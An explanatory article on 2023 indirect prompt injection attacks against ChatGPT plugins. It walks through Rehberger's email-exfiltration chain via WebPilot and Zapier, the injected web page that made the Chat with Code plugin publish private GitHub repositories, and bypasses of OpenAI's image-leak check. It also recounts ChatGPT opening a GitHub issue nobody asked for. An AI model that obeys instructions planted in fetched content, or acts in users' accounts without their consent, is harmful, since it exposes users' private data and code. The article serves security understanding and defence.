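# The 2023 prompt injection that made ChatGPT's Chat with Code plugin publish private GitHub repositories

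## How a web page could make ChatGPT use a plugin

Plugins were third-party services that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could call during a chat in 2023 and early 2024. A language model only produces text, and other software has to act on it. Plugins let ChatGPT search for flights, read web pages and access email accounts, among other things. ChatGPT took in the text that plugins sent back, and a person who controlled that text could sometimes control what ChatGPT did next.

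In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger documented attacks through plugins on his blog, Embrace The Red. In one of them, a web page made ChatGPT switch a user's private repositories (stores of code on the website GitHub) to public.

### How a plugin worked

When OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, its announcement listed twelve outside companies that had built the first ones, including the travel firm Expedia and the automation firm Zapier. The number of plugins grew quickly. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) analysed 268 of them as they stood on 6 June.

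A plugin's developer ran it on their own server and described it to ChatGPT in two files. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of its purpose, one for human readers and one for the model. It also linked to the second file, a specification of the plugin's API (the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). The specification listed the addresses (endpoints) to which ChatGPT could send requests and explained in English what each endpoint did and what data it needed. For example, the specification for the travel site Kayak had an endpoint for flight searches, with a field for the place of departure and a note that Kayak would approximate the place if the request left it out.

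In Iqbal and colleagues' account, the user then installed the plugin from OpenAI's store and enabled it for a conversation. ChatGPT inserted the plugin's description and endpoints into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply. Users did not see the insertion, according to OpenAI documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*. When the user typed a message, the model used the descriptions to decide whether a plugin would help, which endpoint to use and what data to send. ChatGPT sent the request to the plugin's server and added the server's reply to the context. The model could then write its answer or, if the reply seemed to require it, use another plugin.

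ChatGPT chose a plugin by interpreting a few lines of English rather than following a fixed rule, so the wording of those lines could influence its choice. Expedia's description included an instruction to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for travel questions. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it beside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel queries to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, had an instruction to reply only in English. With it enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English, even though it never called the plugin. Neither case was an attack, but both show that a sentence from a third party could change ChatGPT's behaviour just by being in the context.

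Some plugins also worked inside the user's accounts at other services, typically through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. As a developer explains in the forum thread *OAuth via different website*, the other service asks the user for permission on a web page, and OpenAI then obtains an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission. ChatGPT attached the user's token to its requests to the plugin, according to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Whose OpenAI Credits Are Used*. The token identified whose account a request concerned, but not whether that person had wanted the request.

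Zapier's plugin had unusually wide reach because Zapier connects thousands of other applications. Asplund's *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future* gives Knoop's account of how it worked. The user approved ChatGPT's access in a pop-up window, then chose which actions to make available, such as finding an email in Gmail. ChatGPT could call an action with a plain English instruction. A language model at Zapier translated the instruction into a Gmail request. Zapier signed the request with the user's stored credentials and shortened the result to fit comfortably in ChatGPT's context. Users could also restrict actions, for instance by fixing the Slack channel that messages went to, or by letting ChatGPT draft emails but not send them. But they made these choices at set-up, so an email search they had made available stayed available in every later conversation, whatever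 text turned up in it.

### Text from a page as an instruction

A language model receives its input as one long run of text. For ChatGPT, that text included the user's request, the plugin descriptions and whatever the plugins had sent back. Software can label these parts, but in 2023 nothing reliably stopped the model from following an instruction in the wrong part, such as a plugin's output.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The attacker puts instructions into material that a model is likely to read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat. An indirect attacker needs no access to the victim's account or device and can write the text long before the victim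 comes across it. In tests with the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions hidden from visitors to a page still affected the model. The paper compares feeding a model untrusted text to running arbitrary code. The comparison fits plugins well because the model's output could trigger real actions through them.

Iqbal and colleagues found that ChatGPT ran all enabled plugins in the context of the same conversation. If one plugin fetched a web page, the page's text entered that context alongside the descriptions of the user's other plugins. An instruction on the page could name any of those plugins, and the model already had the details for calling it. Plugins shared a context so that they could work together on a request for, say, a flight and a hotel. Iqbal and colleagues proposed isolating plugins from one another, much as browsers isolate websites, and passing information between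 them through a defined channel.

OpenAI prohibited plugin responses from containing instructions for ChatGPT. Several plugins broke this rule, including AI Agents, which returned data with a field named "instructions". Even full compliance would not have solved the problem, because the rule applied to plugin developers, and a browsing plugin passes on pages that its developer did not write.

### The confused deputy and cross-plugin request forgery

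A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* classifies the problem as a form of privilege escalation, in which the attacker gains powers that only the deputy had.

The best-known example on the web is cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. When a user logs in to a site, the browser stores proof of the login and sends it with later requests to that site. If the user then opens an attacker's page, that page can make the browser send the site a request the attacker chose. The site carries out the request because it includes the proof of login. Rehberger gives the example of a page that quietly makes the browser change the firewall settings on the visitor's router. The standard definition, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces, places the fault in the receiving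 application because it does not adequately check that the user meant to send the request.

In ChatGPT's case, the chatbot took the place of the browser, and the OAuth token that of the login. In an earlier post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger suggested the name "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" for an attack in which one plugin fetches text that makes ChatGPT call another plugin with the user's authority. This attack is easier to carry out than CSRF because the attacker doesn't have to forge a request in the format that the target site expects. The injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence, from which the model works out the endpoint and the data.

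It also exposes more than CSRF does in a browser. There, a security rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents the attacker's page from reading the answer to a forged request, so CSRF is mostly useful for changing things, such as a password or a setting, and much less useful for stealing information. ChatGPT had no equivalent barrier. The plugin's answer went into the same context as the attacker's instructions, which could include one to send that answer to the attacker. Rehberger notes in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that read operations are also at risk because ChatGPT has several ways of sending what it reads to an attacker's server.

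The simplest way to send out stolen text was to have a browsing plugin open a web address containing it, since a server can record every address requested from it. The text could also go in the address of an image, because ChatGPT displayed linked images automatically and had to contact their addresses to do so. Rehberger used this method to send out a made-up secret he had typed earlier in the same chat. The image method was less dependable. When Tom's Hardware tried a version by another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, for its article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, ChatGPT declined and described the image as unsafe.

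Because read operations were exposed, OpenAI's rules had a gap. OpenAI required developers to get user confirmation before a plugin made a POST request, the type that programs normally use to submit or change data. A plugin that only looked something up could fall outside this requirement, even if it looked up the user's mail. Apart from a few cases such as logging in, users and plugins also communicated only through ChatGPT, so a plugin that asked for approval in the chat relied on ChatGPT to report the user's answer.

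### The flight search

Rehberger first saw one plugin's response trigger another when he had ChatGPT read a web page through WebPilot, a plugin that fetches and summarises pages. Text on the page led ChatGPT to start a flight search with the Expedia plugin, which he had not asked for.

Tom's Hardware independently reproduced the attack. Its writer copied one of the site's own articles, added an instruction about flights from Seattle to Hawaii at the end, and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started planning a trip. It stated that the user had mentioned wanting to fly to Hawaii on 10 June, and called Expedia without asking. Expedia returned three flights with booking links. The mistaken attribution shows that ChatGPT treated a sentence from the page as something the user had said.

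The harm was slight because Expedia's plugin only searched, and the user would still have had to click a link and pay. Rehberger thought the search wasted little more than time and computing, but pointed out that a page could just as well have made ChatGPT order food through a grocery-shopping plugin.

### The email demonstration

For a more serious test, Rehberger chose Zapier's plugin because it could act as the user. He posted a screenshot of the result on Twitter on 19 May 2023. In a blog entry that day, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Simon Willison called it the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. A proof of concept shows, without harming real victims, that an attack is possible.

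Rehberger breaks the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions for a language model on a website.
2. The victim visits the site with ChatGPT, using a browsing plugin such as WebPilot.
3. The text of the page enters the conversation, and ChatGPT starts to follow the instructions in it.
4. ChatGPT retrieves the user's latest email through Zapier, summarises it and encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address.
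5. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of an address on a server that the attacker controls.
6. ChatGPT has the browsing plugin open that address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker.

Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot opened two addresses, and Zapier read a mailbox that its owner had authorized it to access. The attacker didn't need malware or the victim's password.

Rehberger wrote the instructions to work from inside an ordinary web page, so that anyone able to place text on a page, such as in a comment, could attempt the attack, not only the site's owner. He also instructed ChatGPT to leave the page's contents out of its reply and to proceed without asking permission. He included the second part because ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask. This meant that asking was no real protection, since an attacker could instruct it not to.

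The demonstration produced only a short summary of one email, but Thacker (2023), who explained it on his own blog, pointed out that an attacker who can read password reset emails can take over the accounts behind them. He also explained that the danger remains even if only a mailbox's owner can use the assistant connected to it, because an attacker can leave the injected text on a web page for the owner's assistant to read. Thacker imagined advertisers spreading such text across millions of pages. He advised keeping web browsing and sensitive tools in separate applications.

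The attack worked only if the victim had both plugins enabled and sent ChatGPT to the malicious page, and if ChatGPT then followed the injected instructions. Tom's Hardware cautioned that ChatGPT might do so only half the time or less, but added that a 10 percent success rate would be enough for a thief working at scale. That seems right, because the attack is easy to repeat.

### Zapier's fix

In the post with the screenshot, Rehberger asked OpenAI why there was no human in the loop, and wrote that having one would mitigate at least the request forgery. User confirmation can stop the chain at step 4, before any private data enters the conversation, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself, because the text of the page still reaches the model.

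Zapier quickly added a confirmation of this kind. Its interface had already offered an optional preview of actions. Zapier's *Use AI actions within an AI app*, a help page for a later version of the product, shows how such a check generally works. The user follows a link out of the chat, reviews the action's details, edits them if necessary and clicks a button to run it. The AI application cannot use the results until then.

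Rehberger stressed that the confirmation had to be authenticated, meaning that Zapier had to verify who was giving it. If Zapier had returned a link and treated any visit to it as approval, ChatGPT could have read the link in the conversation. The attacker's page could have included an instruction to open every link that appeared there, and WebPilot would then have approved the action on the user's behalf. A "yes" typed into the chat has a similar weakness, because the plugin receives it only through ChatGPT. A page that requires the user's own Zapier login prevents this, because the user's browser holds that login and a browsing plugin does not.

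The fix interrupted users each time, in a product they use to avoid manual steps. It also covered only what went through Zapier. Rehberger hoped that OpenAI would build a general solution into ChatGPT. Until it did, developers of other plugins that could access a user's accounts each had to add their own check.

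## The attack on the Chat with Code plugin

After the Zapier demonstration, Rehberger looked for other plugins with the same weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he describes how he collected the metadata of all 445 plugins OpenAI had approved by then and picked the 51 that used OAuth. He reasoned that a plugin with OAuth probably acted in the user's name and might have access to personal data or infrastructure. Over several weeks he tested a few of them and found more that were vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery. He chose Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, as the example to publish.

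The post dates from 13 June 2023 or later, because it refers to OpenAI's announcement of function calling, published that day. Chat with Code was still in the store when Rehberger wrote it.

### What the count of 51 can show

The 51 plugins that used a certain login method made up about 11 percent of the store, but that share is weak evidence of how common the flaw was. Rehberger chose which plugins to test and does not report how many he tested or how many failed, so his sample can't be used to estimate the flaw's frequency either.

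OAuth is also an imperfect sign that a plugin was dangerous. *Security study based on the Chatgptplugin system* (2025) describes it as a way for users to sign in through services such as Google or Facebook, with a "scope" that can limit what the plugin may access. Some of the 51 plugins may have used it only to identify their users. A plugin could also be dangerous without OAuth. Iqbal and colleagues found that ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for controlling remote servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys.

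A larger 2024 study, *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* by Yan, Wan and colleagues, examined 1,038 plugins and found 173 with broken access control, meaning their servers returned valid data to requests from outside ChatGPT. A plugin could pass that test and still be vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery, in which the request comes from ChatGPT and carries a valid token.

Rehberger's sample indicates that the problem went beyond Zapier and email. He reports that the plugins he found would have let an attacker read personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines.

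### One endpoint for most of GitHub

Many plugins let ChatGPT perform only a fixed set of actions. For example, an injected instruction could make ChatGPT look up the wrong flight through Kayak's search endpoint, but that endpoint could only search.

The developer of Chat with Code describes it as a "meta plugin" whose endpoints are "completely fluid" in the README, the introductory file in the plugin's public code repository. In practice the plugin had one endpoint, /api/repo. ChatGPT sent it the name of a function from Octokit, GitHub's client library, along with the function's arguments. The plugin ran the function and returned GitHub's raw data. In the README's example, a user asks ChatGPT to describe a repository. ChatGPT chooses the function repos.get, fills in the repository's owner and name, and writes its answer from the data that comes back.

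Octokit's documentation states that most endpoints in GitHub's API have a matching function. The route that fetched a description could therefore also change a repository's files or settings. The library could already change a repository's visibility, so the plugin's developer did not have to write code for it or even think of it.

A Hacker News commenter called the plugin "just a blank check", but its descriptions gave little hint of this range. According to the store entry, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *ChatGPT Plugin Store List*, users could "interact with code repositories, manage issues, and push code". Another commenter quoted the description written for the model, which listed the ability to "access files, modify code, and discuss code implementation" and three sample commands: "list repositories for user", "create issue" and "get readme". Neither description mentioned repository visibility.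 ChatGPT found the right function anyway, presumably because the model had learned about GitHub's API in training.

GitHub's permissions did little to limit what the plugin could do. Users could install Chat with Code without logging in to GitHub, but they had to log in to work with private repositories. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists a permission, "repo", that grants full access to public and private repositories. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, OAuth apps cannot get read-only access to source code. A user who only wanted to ask questions about private code therefore probably had to give the plugin permission to change it too. Any narrower limit would then have had to come from the plugin itself, and the README describes none.

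ChatWithCode, a plugin with a nearly identical name, had a more restricted design than Chat with Code. A plugin directory added it in September 2023, and its three main endpoints retrieved a repository's file structure, fetched a file's contents and extracted functions from a file, according to SkillsIndex's *ChatWithCode*. An injection could still have misused these endpoints to read private code, but none of them could make a repository public. Given the different designs, there is no good reason to assume that ChatWithCode was a later version of Chat with Code.

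### From the web page to the repositories

The attack required the user to have enabled Chat with Code and a browsing plugin such as WebPilot, and to have logged in to GitHub through Chat with Code. When the user asked ChatGPT to visit a page that contained Rehberger's instructions, the browsing plugin fetched the page and ChatGPT followed the instructions. ChatGPT called Chat with Code, which sent requests to GitHub with the user's authority, and GitHub made the user's private repositories public.

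Rehberger withheld the injected text until OpenAI had removed the plugin, then published it on Embrace the Red. The text consists of a few short instructions in plain English. The main instruction is for ChatGPT to use Chat with Code as the logged-in user and make all private repositories public.

Another line on the page tells ChatGPT that it does not need to ask the user to confirm each step. Chat with Code did not require confirmation, so the only remaining obstacle was ChatGPT's tendency to ask for it, which had sometimes interrupted the email attack.

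The other lines made the attack obvious, which suited a demonstration. ChatGPT was to introduce itself as "Mallory", a traditional name for the attacker in cryptography examples, and to write only a few words at a time, with menacing emojis. At the end it was to thank the user, advise care with plugins and list the repositories it had changed, so that the user would know what to repair. A real attacker would more likely have told ChatGPT to stay silent.

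The injected text did not name an account, a repository or a GitHub function. ChatGPT had to work these out, and Rehberger did not publish the requests it sent. The calls below are a reconstruction from the README's format and GitHub's API, with invented names for the owner and the repository:

```
Call 1: find the private repositories
  function:    repos.listForAuthenticatedUser
  attributes:  visibility = "private"

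Call 2: make one public (repeat for each repository found)
  function:    repos.update
  attributes:  owner = "example-user"
               repo = "example-project"
               private = false
```

The setting in the last line changes the repository's visibility. According to AprovanLabs' *repos.update*, a reference page for this GitHub function, "true" makes a repository private and "false" makes it public. Both calls would have gone to the plugin's single endpoint, so a confirmation check would have had to examine the function and its arguments to distinguish a harmless lookup from the publication of someone's code.

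On GitHub's website, the same change takes several steps. According to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, the owner goes to the part of the settings labelled "Danger Zone", selects the new visibility, confirms that the repository is the correct one, acknowledges the effects and clicks a final button. A program that uses the API does not go through these steps.

### What a public repository exposes

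When a repository becomes public, anyone can see its code and fork it, which means making their own copy on GitHub. The history and logs of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks such as tests, also become visible to everyone. Because a repository normally keeps earlier versions of its files, a stranger may still find a password that a developer deleted months ago.

The owner can make the repository private again, but forks that other people made in the meantime remain public, and GitHub cannot recall copies that people downloaded. The owner would have to assume that any password or key in the code or the logs had leaked, and replace it. Making the repository private also erases its stars and watchers, which record the users who have bookmarked or followed it. GitHub described this loss as permanent in a 2025 version of the help page.

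In the email attack, ChatGPT had to send the stolen text to the attacker's server. Making the code public removes that step, because anyone who finds it can download it from GitHub. The attacker would still have had to learn whose repositories had changed, because Rehberger's injection had ChatGPT report them only to the user. GitHub publishes the change as activity, so an attacker who was watching might have found them that way. An extra instruction could also have sent the names to the attacker through the browsing plugin.

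### What Rehberger demonstrated

The main evidence that the attack made private repositories public is a screenshot in Rehberger's first post. He had already taken down the page with the malicious instructions, and he does not say how often the attack worked or how many repositories it changed. No one seems to have independently reproduced it, though Tom's Hardware did repeat the flight search.

Rehberger also published a milder test that readers could try at their own risk with WebPilot and Chat with Code. It created a new repository in the user's account and opened an issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, in every private repository. Embrace The Red includes a picture of the result. The test makes the main claim more credible because, much like the attack, it requires ChatGPT to find all the private repositories and change something in each one without the user asking.

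The evidence for the theft of code is weaker. The post's title warns readers that their source code could be stolen, and Rehberger lists theft among the things a malicious page could do, but he does not show any code reaching an attacker's server. Theft was probably feasible, since Chat with Code could return the contents of files and the email attack had already sent private text out through WebPilot. But the ChatGPT output that Willison quoted from that attack describes a plan to summarise the email in 20 words. Sending out a whole codebase in web addresses would have taken far more requests, and ChatGPT would have had to carry out each one correctly.

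In a later paper, *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) described only the change in the repositories' visibility, which he classified as a loss of confidentiality. The plugin changed a permission setting, which exposed the information.

The attack has no known victims. Rehberger does report one case in which ChatGPT opened a GitHub issue that an ordinary user had not asked for. The user had enabled Chat with Code and another browsing plugin, Link Reader, but the incident appears to have been an accident.

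### An injection through the same plugin

Rehberger added that the attack might not need a browsing plugin, because the injected instructions could arrive through the same plugin that carried them out. He was still exploring this idea and did not demonstrate it.

Chat with Code's design makes the idea plausible, because the plugin returned raw data from GitHub, where much of the text comes from strangers. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to describe someone else's public repository, as in the README's example, and ChatGPT fetched a file in which the owner had hidden instructions. Those instructions would enter the conversation through Chat with Code, and ChatGPT could then use the plugin again to change the user's private repositories.

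Some of the proposed defences would not stop this version. Thacker had advised users to keep web browsing and sensitive tools in separate applications, but here the sensitive tool would bring in the untrusted text. Iqbal and colleagues' proposal to isolate plugins from one another would not help much, because the instructions and the action would both pass through the same plugin. A limit on what Chat with Code could do, or a confirmation step that ChatGPT could not complete for the user, would still apply.

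## The plugin's removal and OpenAI's response

Chat with Code stayed in the plugin store after Rehberger published his attack. OpenAI removed it later, within hours of a Hacker News discussion about an accident involving the plugin. By then OpenAI had known for months that plugins could expose ChatGPT to prompt injection.

### Warnings before the removal

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 (Willison, 2023, *23rd March 2023*). In the announcement, *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI said its red-teamers (testers who look for ways to misuse a system) had found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it had added several safeguards and that the findings were one reason it was releasing plugins gradually.

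In these scenarios the plugin itself was malicious, whereas Rehberger's attacks used legitimate plugins that passed on a stranger's text. As one precaution, OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which programs normally use to fetch information, so it could read a page but not submit a form. That limit offered no protection once a user combined a third-party browsing plugin with another plugin that could make changes.

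Rehberger reported his first finding, a way to leak chat data through images, on 9 April 2023. OpenAI classified it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. In his later post on Chat with Code, he wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about plugin vulnerabilities at least four times over several months, with little or no success or feedback. He elsewhere mentions "lengthy discussions" with the company in April, so his complaint seems to be mainly that they led to little.

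After the email demonstration in May, Rehberger wrote that plugin developers had little or no security guidance. OpenAI then added a rule to its store criteria that it would reject any plugin that took actions without user confirmation. Rehberger welcomed the rule and felt "slightly responsible" for it. But Chat with Code was in the store despite lacking this confirmation step, which he took as a sign that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule.

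OpenAI publicly acknowledged the weakness on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a post introducing a feature that let developers connect its models to functions in their own software. OpenAI mentioned a proof of concept in which untrusted data from a tool's output made the model do things it was not supposed to do. Willison (2023), in *13th June 2023*, observed that this acknowledged prompt injection, "though not by name". Rehberger suspected that OpenAI meant his research, which it did not credit.

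OpenAI wrote that it was working on the problem and advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Only the confirmation step could have stopped Rehberger's attacks, since a trustworthy browsing plugin can still fetch a malicious page.

### The accidental GitHub issue

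Embrace the Red reports that a Reddit user titled a post "This is scary! Posting stuff by itself" after a ChatGPT conversation produced a GitHub issue the user hadn't requested. The user had also enabled Link Reader, a browsing plugin that could in principle have brought in an injection from a web page. But there is no sign of one, and an attacker would have gained little from creating the issue.

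On Hacker News, one commenter searched the plugin's source code for a prompt telling the model to open issues and did not find one. Another pointed out that the plugin's description for the model gave "create issue" as a sample command, and thought ChatGPT could have taken opening an issue as the natural next step. This commenter put much of the blame on OpenAI's interface, because the user had evidently not realised what the plugin could do.

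The commenter also pointed to ChatGPT's promise in the Reddit user's chat to ask for permission in future. That promise could apply only to the same conversation, and even there nothing ensured that ChatGPT would keep it. A user who believed it might have left the plugin enabled.

The first commenter suggested adding an instruction to the plugin's prompt to prevent such behaviour. This might have made accidents rarer, but an attacker could have countered it with another instruction. A confirmation step outside the model's control would have worked against both accidents and attacks, because it doesn't depend on what caused the model to act.

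### What prompted the removal

OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours after the accident reached the front page of Hacker News. According to Embrace the Red, OpenAI said the plugin broke the rule on user confirmation. In the plugin's README, the developer gives the reason as "too autonomous", in quotation marks, and says the plugin is awaiting an update that will require explicit confirmation before it posts or deletes anything.

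The rule doesn't explain the timing, because the plugin was already breaking it when Rehberger published his attack. He had shown a much worse outcome than an unwanted GitHub issue, yet the plugin stayed in the store. The publicity around the accident most likely prompted the removal. "Too autonomous" also describes the accident better than the attack, in which ChatGPT was following someone else's instructions.

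The attack may still have contributed to the plugin's removal. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion linked to Rehberger's post and warned that the plugin could make private repositories public, so anyone at OpenAI who read the thread could have learned of both problems. OpenAI may also have been reviewing the plugin already. But if Rehberger's reports or his post had been enough on their own, OpenAI would probably have removed the plugin sooner.

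The update the developer described would have prevented the accident, but it might not have stopped the attack, because making a repository public changes a setting and does not obviously count as posting or deleting. The update also would not have covered reading private code.

Rehberger was glad that OpenAI had removed the plugin, but warned that others remained vulnerable.

### Who should have fixed it

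OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and left developers to build the confirmation step. This arrangement had some merit, because a developer knows what each request does and can decide which ones need approval, and asking users to approve every request would soon have annoyed them.

Rehberger objected that OpenAI did not enforce its own rule, and that a fix in ChatGPT would have spared every developer from solving the same problem. He had been contacting plugin developers privately, but some never replied and some of the web addresses in their listings were dead. He wrote in Embrace The Red that this approach no longer scaled with so many new plugins. He accepted that plugins were still a beta product, but wanted OpenAI to put quality before quantity.

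In his earlier post on the email attack, Rehberger had proposed that one plugin should not be able to trigger another by default, at least when the stakes were high. He also proposed that ChatGPT show the user which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps let the user edit the data. Embrace the Red also recommends isolation, which keeps a model that reads untrusted text separate from the one that controls the tools.

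Rehberger was right on the main point, because only OpenAI's software handled both the web page and the request to Chat with Code. A plugin developer could add a confirmation step, as Zapier had done, but could not tell a forged request from a real one, so the user had to confirm both.

Some developers disliked that trade-off. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked what the company was doing about the risk after a security team passed on an article about it. Saif thought Zapier's approval page made the product worse to use and wanted a middle ground, especially for plugins with access to email. One reply suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page. Another said that any easy solution would already be running, and recommended a commercial product that tries to detect prompt injection.

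### An outside study of the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues provide evidence about the store from outside this dispute. They first listed ways plugins, users and ChatGPT could harm one another, based on attacks on earlier platforms such as phones and web browsers. They then downloaded the manifests and API specifications of the 268 plugins and read them by hand. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tested it in ChatGPT. They revised the list as they went, and finished the analysis on 31 July 2023.

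The table gives some of their counts. A plugin could fall into more than one row.

| What an attacker could aim to do | Plugins with risky behaviour of this kind |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account at another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
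| Influence the requests sent to another plugin | 2 |

These figures describe what plugins could have done if their developers were malicious or careless. Iqbal and colleagues did not accuse the developers of bad intent and did not attack any plugin. They also did not test each plugin for cross-plugin request forgery, so the 2 in the last row is not an estimate of how many plugins were vulnerable to Rehberger's attack.

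Their findings on the review process are more relevant to the dispute. OpenAI prohibited developers from charging for plugins, but PlaylistAI sent users to a payment page and mentioned the charge in its description. The store criteria required correct grammar and banned the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin" from descriptions. The description of a plugin called SEO had spelling mistakes, and edX's used both banned words. A reviewer could have caught these violations by reading the files. A missing confirmation step is harder to spot because someone has to run the plugin, so it is not surprising that Chat with Code passed review.

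Iqbal and colleagues state that a single person reviewed all the plugins, citing a joke on Twitter, apparently by Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI, about having to "personally test 100's of chatgpt plugins". The joke suggests a small team but does not prove that one person did all the work. The researchers considered submitting a harmful plugin to test the review, but decided against it because it might have hurt real users. Their argument that enforcement was weak relies partly on Rehberger's post about Chat with Code, so the two sources are not fully independent on that point.

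OpenAI's reply to the study resembled its reply to Rehberger in April. OpenAI thanked the researchers but concluded that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform. One plugin company told them that it had also reported a problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

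After the removal, Rehberger noted in slides for a conference talk, Embrace The Red's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), that many plugins in the store were vulnerable despite OpenAI's rule. In September he wrote that OpenAI was still not enforcing the rule consistently.

### A confirmation step in ChatGPT itself

OpenAI eventually added a confirmation step to ChatGPT, but for custom GPTs, the successor to plugins. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user (the builder) sets up for a particular purpose. It can call outside services through "actions", which work much like plugins and also rely on an API specification.

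In that specification, the builder can mark an operation as consequential with a field named x-openai-isConsequential. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action. The field works as follows:

- If the builder sets it to "true", ChatGPT must ask the user for confirmation every time.
- If the builder sets it to "false", ChatGPT shows an "always allow" button, with which the user can stop the questions.
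- If the builder leaves it out, ChatGPT treats GET requests as "false" and all other requests as "true".

This improved on the plugin rule because most requests that change data now required the user's confirmation by default. ChatGPT's own software prompted the user, so a plugin no longer had to rely on the model to pass on the answer. Rehberger, who had called for a control of this kind, approved of it but thought the prompt should show more clearly what the action was about to do.

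Builders could still weaken the protection. In the forum thread *Custom GPTs*, one builder complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation each time it sent text to a server, and another user recommended setting the field to "false". The default also protected reading less than writing. Once a user had clicked "always allow" on an action that fetched private email, an injected instruction could presumably have used that action without further confirmation.

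The flag would not have suited Chat with Code well, because all the plugin's functions went through one endpoint. With "true", ChatGPT would have asked before every harmless lookup. With "false", a user who clicked "always allow" to look up a repository would also have allowed ChatGPT to publish it. The developer would have had to split the endpoint for the flag to treat lookups and publishing differently.

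### The partial fix for image leaks

OpenAI also returned to the image leak it had declined to fix in April 2023. In September, Rehberger showed that plugins made the leak more serious. An image address can carry only a limited amount of text, so his injected instructions had ChatGPT save the whole conversation with another plugin, for example as a document, a diagram or a video with subtitles. The plugin returned a link to the saved file, and ChatGPT leaked the link through an image address. ChatGPT hesitated when he told it to "backup" the conversation, but went ahead when he told it to "document" it. He sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated response.

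OpenAI released a fix in December. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app sent its address to an OpenAI server, which checked whether it was safe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger called this a step in the right direction but found a way around part of it. He set up one image address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, and the check let nine of the 36 through. He sent out the word "hi" by requesting one image per letter. The method was slow and easy to notice. ChatGPT's iPhone app did not have the check, so the original attack still worked there.

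In *21st December 2023*, Willison (2023) called the design "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside websites. Checking each address kept some outside images working, but it also let attackers look for ways around the check. Tenable (2025), a security company, later found that the check always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the real site, so an attacker whose pages appeared in Bing could use those links to get past the check.

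### The end of plugins

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let users continue existing ones until 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI attributed the decision to users and builders adopting GPTs, not to security.

Plugins had struggled commercially almost from the start. In *8th June 2023*, Willison (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said they lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them in that form. Willison used OpenAI's browsing and code tools daily but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping. The security problems may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to end plugins, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

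### The 2024 retest

Once plugins were gone, Rehberger tested whether a web page could still make ChatGPT use its tools. His old demonstrations no longer worked, and other researchers had noticed the same change. He suspected that OpenAI now had a second model check whether the returned text still fitted the user's request. Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* reports that he got past the new protection with "minor prompting tricks".

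Rehberger published three demonstrations using GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT at the time. In the first, a page made ChatGPT add entries to its memory, a feature that stores facts about the user for later conversations. In the second, a page made ChatGPT generate an image based on those memories. In the third, a page made ChatGPT delete them. He reported that the memory attacks worked almost 100 percent of the time. The instructions were again in ordinary English, though one was presented as a challenge for the model.

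The damage in OpenAI's own tools was less serious than the publication of private code, but responsibility was easier to assign. OpenAI had built the browser, the image generator and the memory feature itself, so it could not leave the confirmation step to an outside developer. Rehberger was surprised that the company had not fully dealt with the problem in these tools.

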